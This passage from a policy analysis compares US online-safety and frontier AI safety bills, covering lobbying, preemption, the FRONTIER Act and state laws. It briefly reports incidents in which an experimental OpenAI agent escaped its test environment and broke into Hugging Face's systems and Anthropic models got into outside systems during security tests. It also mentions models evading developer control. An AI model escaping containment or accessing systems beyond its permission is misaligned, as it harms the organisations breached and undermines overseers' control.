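Several codes are debatable. ByteDance was the only company the TikTok law named, so its opposition is coded as industry opposition, although most other platforms did not get involved. In 2024, Biden urged the House to pass KOSA, but his support had little influence on the Republican Speaker. In 2026, Trump's White House offered to support KOSA as part of a trade for a three-year block on state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

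EARN IT is the hardest bill to classify as narrow or broad. It is narrow under the rule because it covers one kind of illegal content. But its standard of liability would have varied from state to state, so a coder who gave more weight to how predictable the duty was would call it broad.

The next table counts how many bills passed with and without each feature.

| Feature | Passed with it | Passed without it |
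|---|---|---|
| Narrow duty | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| No opposition from large companies | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| White House backing | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Must-pass vehicle | 1 of 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Preemption | 0 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Speech risk | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

### What fits each explanation and what does not

Sponsors had to scale back two of the four laws, which fits the idea that existing policy has an advantage. FOSTA lost its looser standard of liability, and ByteDance got more time to sell. Krehbiel's model predicts this, since a sponsor can win over the pivotal senator by moving the bill closer to current law. But the model does not easily explain why DEFIANCE has not become law. No senator objected when it passed the Senate, so every pivot in that chamber apparently preferred it to existing law, and there is little sign that a House majority disagrees.

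The gatekeeping explanation fits DEFIANCE and ADPPA best. It also fits the House votes on the laws that passed, because none of them divided the majority party. Republicans voted 197 to 15 for the TikTok bill, for example. They were much less united on KOSA, and a leader who wants to avoid splitting his party would treat the two bills differently even if he liked both. EARN IT is harder to explain this way. Leaders of both parties declined to bring it to the floor, possibly because the dispute over encryption would have taken up floor time and the bill would still have fallen short of 60 votes.

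The record also fits the lobbying explanation fairly well. Congress passed three of the four bills that no large company fought, but only one of the five that some or all large companies fought. The two exceptions are DEFIANCE, which has stalled without visible corporate opposition, and the TikTok law, which passed despite ByteDance's opposition. ByteDance had few American allies, though, and a bill aimed at Google or Apple would probably have met a more united industry.

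Companies also fight hardest against the bills that would cost them most, which tend to be the broad ones. Every broad bill faced at least some opposition from large companies, and the four bills they left alone were all narrow. The only narrow bills they opposed were the TikTok law, which passed, and EARN IT, which stalled. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of opposition from the effect of breadth.

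Congress passed none of the three broad bills, which supports the sceptics' case. Their claim about free speech is weaker. Civil liberties groups warned that FOSTA, the TikTok law and the Take It Down Act all threatened speech, and Congress passed all three. No court had ruled on any of them when Congress voted, so members could not know whether the laws would survive a challenge. A speech objection seems to matter mainly when leaders or members already have another reason to hesitate.

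### How much nine cases can show

Bills with a speech objection passed three times out of five, and bills without one passed once out of four. Few people think that opposition from civil liberties groups helps a bill, so gaps of this size in the table's other columns are weak evidence too. The figures for White House backing are exactly the same, but other evidence, including the study of 98 lobbying issues, gives better reason to think that presidential support helps.

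The gap for breadth is larger but could still be luck. If four of the nine bills had passed at random, all four would have been narrow about 12 percent of the time. The coding of EARN IT is debatable, and counting it as broad would lower the figure to 4 percent, so whether the result looks notable depends on that one choice.

The comparison also depends on which columns the table includes. Of the four bills that let individuals sue (FOSTA, ADPPA, EARN IT and DEFIANCE), only FOSTA passed, while three of the other five became law. A right to sue separates the bills that passed from those that stalled as well as White House backing does, and it is another possible reason for House leaders to schedule the Take It Down Act and not DEFIANCE.

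The cases are also well-known bills, four of them chosen because they passed, so the success rate of four in nine can't show the odds for an ordinary technology bill. They share sponsors and leaders, so they are not fully independent. A fairer study would list every bill since 2017 that put duties on technology companies and got through a committee, and have two people code the bills without knowing which ones passed. That would probably yield several dozen cases, enough to test breadth and industry opposition together. The current comparison supports the modest conclusion that narrow bills have done better than broad ones, but that being narrow has not been enough to ensure passage.

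### What evidence would settle the disagreements

A floor vote is the best evidence of whether a stalled bill would pass. For KOSA, the House would need to vote on an amendment restoring the duty of care, which the fast procedure ruled out in June. For DEFIANCE, a vote under suspension of the rules would be enough. Defeat would be strong evidence against the gatekeeping explanation. Passage by a margin like 409 to 2 would show that scheduling was the obstacle.

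Public statements are a poor guide to how members would vote. By 2 December Semblen had found statements on DEFIANCE from only eight of the 533 serving members, all in favour. Party whips have better information because they count votes privately before leaders schedule a bill. The political scientist C. Lawrence Evans used old whip counts from members' archives in *The Whips* (2018). Similar records may eventually show how members said they would vote on KOSA.

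To tell whether lobbying money or a bill's design explains its fate, researchers need to know how much each company spent on each bill. Federal filings do not show this, but Wisconsin requires organisations to report how they divide their lobbying time among bills. Researchers could check whether similar bills there fared worse when companies spent more time on them. It would also help to see what happens to a broad bill after large companies stop fighting it. If Meta's settlement with the states already obliges it to make many of the changes KOSA would require, the company may lose interest in blocking the bill. If KOSA still stalled, its design or its place in the schedule would seem a more likely cause than lobbying.

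Experiments suggest that public pressure can change votes. Daniel Bergan found that emails from supporters of a smoking ban made New Hampshire legislators considerably more likely to vote for it. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points.

Both experiments measured votes on bills that reached the floor, so neither tested whether calls can persuade a chair or a Speaker to schedule a bill, which is what KOSA and DEFIANCE need. Calls from TikTok users in 2024 did not stop a committee vote the same day, but those callers wanted to block a bill whose supporters were already united. An advocacy group could run a better test by randomly choosing which state committee chairs its members call, since hundreds of these chairs decide which bills get a hearing.

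## How AI safety bills have fared so far

Legislators have been writing AI safety bills for about three years. These bills require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. California and New York have enacted such laws, but Congress has not. Its members have spent much of those three years arguing over whether federal law should override state law.

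### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, a threshold that few if any models had reached at the time. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had a duty of care much like KOSA's, requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a mass-casualty weapon or an attack causing $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

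The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Elon Musk and the screen actors' union. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did eight California Democrats in Congress. The AI company Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several in August, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

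The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in a June 2025 report they favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

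SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The bill protects employees who warn of serious dangers from retaliation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of California's. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

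Suppose a developer learns from testing that a new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, and adds a filter that blocks most such requests. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, even if the developer's own plan allowed it. Under SB 53, the state can act only if the developer departs from its published plan or misleads the public, so the developer may release the model if the plan permits it with such a filter.

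### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course in a single year. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it.

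Governor Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as New York governors often do. She had negotiated changes that brought the text much closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and called for a federal law as well.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed and amended |
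|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
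| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states the legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models by a wide margin, but the ban did not survive the governor's review. In Krehbiel's model, each governor would be the pivot, whose agreement the sponsors could win only by moving the bill closer to existing law. The companies' lobbying pushed in the same direction, since most of them stopped opposing the bills once the ban was gone. Two cases are too few to separate the governors' influence from that of the lobbying.

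California legislators cut a third-party audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before its final vote, but Illinois lawmakers included one in SB 315, which they passed in May 2026. Neither California's law nor New York's requires such audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The attempt to block state laws

Large AI developers and their investors have argued that 50 different sets of state rules would slow them down. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into that year's main budget bill, which could pass the Senate by simple majority. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn, worried about a Tennessee law that protects singers from AI copies of their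 voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned it a day later.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban on state AI laws. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban, because Cruz and others who had wanted one voted to remove it once they knew it would lose. Still, the ban was defeated without a filibuster. Like the bills it was meant to prevent, it would have changed existing policy, and it met the same difficulty.

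House leaders tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill that autumn and gave up in early December. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some broadband money. He also directed his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects.

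A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so preemption still needs an act of Congress or a court ruling. When federal AI legislation stalls, the California and New York laws stay in place and other states can add more. This gives the AI industry a reason to want federal legislation and gives safety advocates something to bargain with. Platforms, by contrast, keep the lighter rules they prefer when KOSA stalls.

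### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to strike this trade in June 2026. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties close to California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

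The preemption clause covered more than catastrophic risk. Among the laws affected, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images. Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The draft also had a problem with the White House, which was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

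Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill, H.R. 9925, started with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, all of which have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations.

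| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties, added to those of the tiers above |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly compliance audit, register with the government |
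| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed independent verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

The spending test closes a gap in the June draft. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would have fallen below the draft's $500 million revenue line, but it is in FRONTIER's large tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors also shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

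FRONTIER's verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a much more open question than whether a company has followed its own plan, and answering it requires measurements that nobody yet knows how to make well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

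The bill's strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for example because it has begun evading its developer's control, the verifier must tell the Secretary within three days. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if time allows. That order lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, so the government could halt a model for up to 135 days before it had to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

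Developers might accept this power more readily than expected. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, so a company would know who could act against its model and how to appeal. As a state bill, California's SB 1047 could not have limited federal officials in this way.

FRONTIER's preemption is also narrower than the draft's. States could not add new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. But Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation,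 objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### The Senate draft and the November outline

Meanwhile, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were writing a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters account of what it would do, based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed over who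 should run the safety tests.

Thune and Cruz helped write the draft, so it had the support of the people who control the schedule, which KOSA lacked in 2024. It still did not advance. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and John Barrasso, who counts votes for Senate Republicans, said no solution was close enough for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both remarks and found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. President Trump had just called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and "can self-regulate".

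Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and has published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Other members proposed smaller measures. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring an off switch in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the House effort to an incident that July, when an experimental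 OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a version in which companies would control the switch, and he planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September. He said a larger AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The same day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

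Beyer published an outline of another bill on 19 November with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. It differs from FRONTIER mainly in its treatment of state law. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text.

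| Proposal | Stage reached | Power to stop a model | Stricter state laws on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Introduced in the House | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (September) | Under negotiation, no public text by mid-September | Government could block release | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Outline | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | Preserved |

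These proposals agree on more than the KOSA texts do. All of them apply to the most advanced models and would let the government stop a model in some circumstances, which no state law does. But they differ widely on preemption. The House and Senate KOSA texts moved closer on preemption only in June 2026, and Congress has still not enacted either.

Also on 19 November, Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members who work together on the subject. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 29 members, including the chairs, of whom eight are Republicans. Three of the Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Peters is now also a sponsor of FRONTIER.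 The three had objected to SB 1047 partly because they thought Congress should handle the subject, so they have not necessarily changed their minds, but they can no longer cite the lack of a federal proposal.

### Public opinion and election spending

Polls on AI regulation resemble polls on online safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found in 2025 that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. AP-NORC titled the report on its October 2026 poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Neither result shows what people think of licensed verifiers or of overriding state laws, the issues that divide members of Congress.

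There is less evidence that AI safety decided many votes in November 2026. Voters have met AI mostly through data centres, chatbots and worries about jobs. In Georgia in November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that sets electricity rates after a campaign partly about data centres' demand for power. Catastrophic risk is further from voters' daily lives. Seven weeks before the midterms, with warnings about AI in the news, several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

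AI companies and their investors spent far more on the elections than on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, a small fraction of Meta's total. But Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, raised $125 million that year, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Carson, the critic of Trahan's preemption clause, helped found it.

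It is hard to tell what this money has achieved. In the March 2026 Illinois primaries, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed both Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. An Anthropic-funded group spent more than $1 million on Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary and is now in the House AI safety caucus. Groups that back likely winners will have some successes whether or not their money helps, and few of the advertisements were about AI.

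In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores, the New York sponsor, as its first target while he was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Hochul signed his bill a month later anyway, though in a much weaker form. The threat may have had more effect on legislators considering similar bills elsewhere, but a decision not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Attempts to pass preemption, the industry's clearest request, failed in 2025 despite heavy lobbying, and Congress has still not passed it.

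### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal goes further than any of the bills, which deal mainly with the release and safe handling of models and barely address how fast companies may build them.

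David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, usually by making entry expensive for smaller rivals. The charge is somewhat plausible for rules that every developer must meet, since Anthropic already has a safety staff and a new company would have to hire one. It is less plausible for a bill like FRONTIER, whose strictest requirements start at $10 billion of spending. A mandatory wait would hurt the leading laboratories most in the short run, though it could also make them harder to overtake.

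Even a weak charge that an AI bill favours big companies can do political damage, because a member who dislikes regulation can use it to justify voting no. That argument was never available against KOSA.

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, two weeks after Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrails beyond a strong and smart president, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government is to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

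These commitments overlap with what FRONTIER would require, but they carry no fines and the companies can withdraw. Members who do not want to vote can point to the accord as a reason to wait. If the audits are done properly, though, the companies will already have paid much of the cost of complying with a statute and will have less reason to fight one. Tillis told Roll Call in September that the industry should work out its own rules and that Congress "could codify some of them".

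### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and take over on 3 January. Every federal bill described here expires that day unless Congress passes it first. Congress is also considering AI chip export controls in this year's defence bill, but those restrict sales to foreign buyers and put no safety duties on developers.

With the change, Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor, and Cruz will no longer set the Commerce Committee's agenda. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so a bill with weak duties and broad preemption would probably have a harder time there than under Cruz.

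A bill will need the same number of votes under new leaders. Senate Democrats will need Republicans to reach 60, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. If all 435 House members voted on an override, a united party with 225 seats would need 65 members of the other party to reach two-thirds. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push the new majority's more ambitious ideas towards light regulation.

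Trump might sign a bill that pairs modest duties with preemption of state laws. His executive order asked for a federal law that overrides the states, and in 2026 his aides offered to support KOSA in exchange for a three-year block on state AI laws. Many Democrats would find such a trade hard to accept, and rejecting it would leave the California and New York laws in place.

### How AI safety differs from online safety

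Large technology companies disagreed about KOSA too, but the companies it would have affected most opposed it. In AI, the frontier developers themselves are split. Anthropic has endorsed state legislation and paid for a campaign in favour of safeguards. OpenAI has published its own blueprint for federal audits, while its president has funded a committee that opposes strict state rules. Members who want to support an AI bill can therefore find a leading company that agrees with them. But the companies that accept federal duties mostly want preemption in return, and preemption loses the bills much of their support among safety groups and Democrats.

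AI safety bills draw fewer free speech objections because they regulate tests, plans and security rather than what users may read or post. A rule on whether a model can help make a nerve agent does not divide the parties as KOSA's clauses on anxiety and depression did. Some companies still object on free speech grounds. Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California's law on training-data summaries, arguing partly that the state was compelling it to speak. Courts might treat mandatory reports on catastrophic risk as compelled speech, or hear claims that an order to withdraw a model is censorship.

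The catastrophes that AI safety bills aim to prevent have not happened. KOSA's most effective advocates are parents who say platforms contributed to their children's deaths, and bills on catastrophic risk have no equivalent group. Parents whose children died after conversations with chatbots have testified to Congress, but their cases bear more on chatbot rules than on frontier safety. The July incident and three others that Anthropic disclosed, in which its models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests, gave sponsors concrete examples to cite. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited them in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), two days after the sponsors finished their summary of the bill. The incidents caused no deaths, and seven weeks later Roll Call reported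 that Congress was still far from agreement.

Both sides can use national security as an argument. Concern about China helped the TikTok law pass quickly, and the danger of a model that helps attackers break into power grids is easier to explain than the danger of an endless feed. Johnson cites the rivalry with China to argue against regulation, saying that the United States would lose its lead under a moratorium. Security concerns also bring more agencies, and therefore more congressional committees, into the dispute. FRONTIER gives the main role to the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan has defended her choice of Commerce by saying it would work in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

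## Which features make an AI safety bill more or less likely to pass

Sponsors can choose some of the features that affect an AI safety bill's chances, such as the duties it imposes and the agency that enforces them, but not others, such as the president's position or who chairs a committee. Each feature has a grade for the strength of its evidence. High confidence means that several kinds of evidence agree, and low confidence means that the true effect could easily be zero.

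### Duties, thresholds and agencies

Congress passes rules that require companies to report information more readily than rules that require officials to judge whether a product is safe. Companies can estimate the cost of writing a report, so they have less reason to fight a reporting rule than an open-ended standard.

The best evidence comes from the states. Legislators in California and New York passed bills banning unreasonably risky releases, but both governors signed a frontier law only after the ban was removed. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, and that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Congress, the REPORT Act, which extended an existing reporting duty, passed without a recorded vote, while KOSA's duty of care has been stalled for almost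 five years.

The TikTok law let the government bar a product and passed in 50 days, so including such a power doesn't always stop a bill. The main federal AI proposals of 2026 also include some power to stop a model, so members evidently think the idea has some chance. Reporting rules would very likely pass more easily than a duty of care, and probably more easily than a narrow emergency power.

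Senators in talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar considered a stronger bill, with both a duty of care and a power to block releases. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For example, a developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent might have to hand over its test results and explain its filters. The duty would then work more like a reporting rule than like KOSA's duty of care, which the FTC would enforce by suing.

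The negotiators still could not agree. Cruz wanted to address biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts to test their models, Stan reported. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) attributed the impasse to differences over how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce anything before the election. The stalled talks fit the idea that stronger duties reduce support, but the senators also disagreed over who should run the tests.

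Most frontier bills exempt small firms so that thousands of start-ups have no reason to lobby against them. California and New York both limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The drawback is that the companies still covered may be the ones with the most lobbyists, as with the antitrust bill AICOA, which covered only the largest platforms and stalled. Newsom also cited SB 1047's focus on the largest models as a reason for his veto. Nearly every frontier bill has such an exemption, so there are few bills without one to compare against, and confidence that exemptions affect passage is low.

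Using an existing agency probably improves a bill's chances a little, though confidence in this is also low. A new agency needs a budget and a confirmed head, and opponents can attack it as more bureaucracy. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have written existing programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Senator Michael Bennet's 2022 proposal for a new federal commission on digital platforms never got a committee vote. But Congress did create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, and existing agencies can have opponents too, as the FTC does in the dispute over KOSA.

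### Preemption

Preempting state AI laws gains a bill the support of much of the industry but costs it the support of governors, state attorneys general and safety groups. Unions and consumer advocates also objected to the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is the clearest evidence that preemption without new duties fails.

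The KIDS Act suggests that a bill's chances depend partly on how much state law it preempts. It won broad support in the House only after negotiators preserved stronger state laws, although they changed other provisions too.

The Lautenberg Act, a 2016 chemical safety law, shows that trading stronger federal regulation for limits on state rules (preemption) can work. The Environmental Protection Agency got more power to test and restrict chemicals, and manufacturers got limits on new state rules. Existing state restrictions mostly survived, and the House passed the final text 403 to 12. Frontier developers and state legislators could strike a similar bargain, but the chemical negotiations took about three years. Confidence is high that broad preemption alone lowers a bill's chances, but only moderate that narrow preemption, exchanged for real duties, raises them.

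### Developers, the White House and committee chairs

A leading developer's support lets a member of Congress vote for regulation without seeming hostile to the industry. Newsom signed SB 53 after Anthropic endorsed it, and FOSTA passed after the platforms' trade group began supporting it. But the DEFIANCE Act has waited almost a year for a House vote despite OpenAI's support, and KOSA failed to pass in 2024 despite support from Microsoft, Snap and X. Lobbying seems to be better at stopping bills than at passing them, so an endorsement from Anthropic probably matters less than whether Meta, Google and the investors behind Leading the Future stop opposing a bill. Confidence in the effect of partial industry support is moderate.

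The White House has more influence. In the study of 98 lobbying issues, groups defending existing policy usually lost when the administration opposed them, and Congress has not overridden a veto since January 2021. The president's support is much less decisive. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal of a cybersecurity law and has not got it. Confidence is high that the president's opposition lowers a bill's chances and moderate that his support raises them.

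The cybersecurity law also shows that a committee chair can block a bill with bipartisan support. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share information about cyber threats with one another or the government. A long-term renewal has support in both parties and both chambers. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has refused to allow one unless it includes his amendment barring officials from pressing platforms to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bipartisan renewal bills and cannot get either past Paul.

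A committee chair has more power to stop a bill than to pass one. Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014) that chairs are much better than other members at moving their own bills. Ted Cruz's Take It Down Act is a recent example. However, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, sponsored a renewal of the cybersecurity law, and House leaders had not brought it to the floor by October even though his committee approved it unanimously. Confidence is high that a hostile chair can stop a bill and moderate that a chair's sponsorship helps.

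### Children, China and matching texts

Few members want to vote against protecting children or in favour of China, so a bill on either subject starts with an advantage. This helped the Take It Down Act and the TikTok law, but KOSA and EARN IT stalled even though they were about children too. Concern about China can also count against AI safety bills, since Speaker Johnson argues that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Confidence is moderate that concern about China helps bills that restrict a Chinese company or sales to China, and low that it helps bills that regulate American developers and cite China as a reason.

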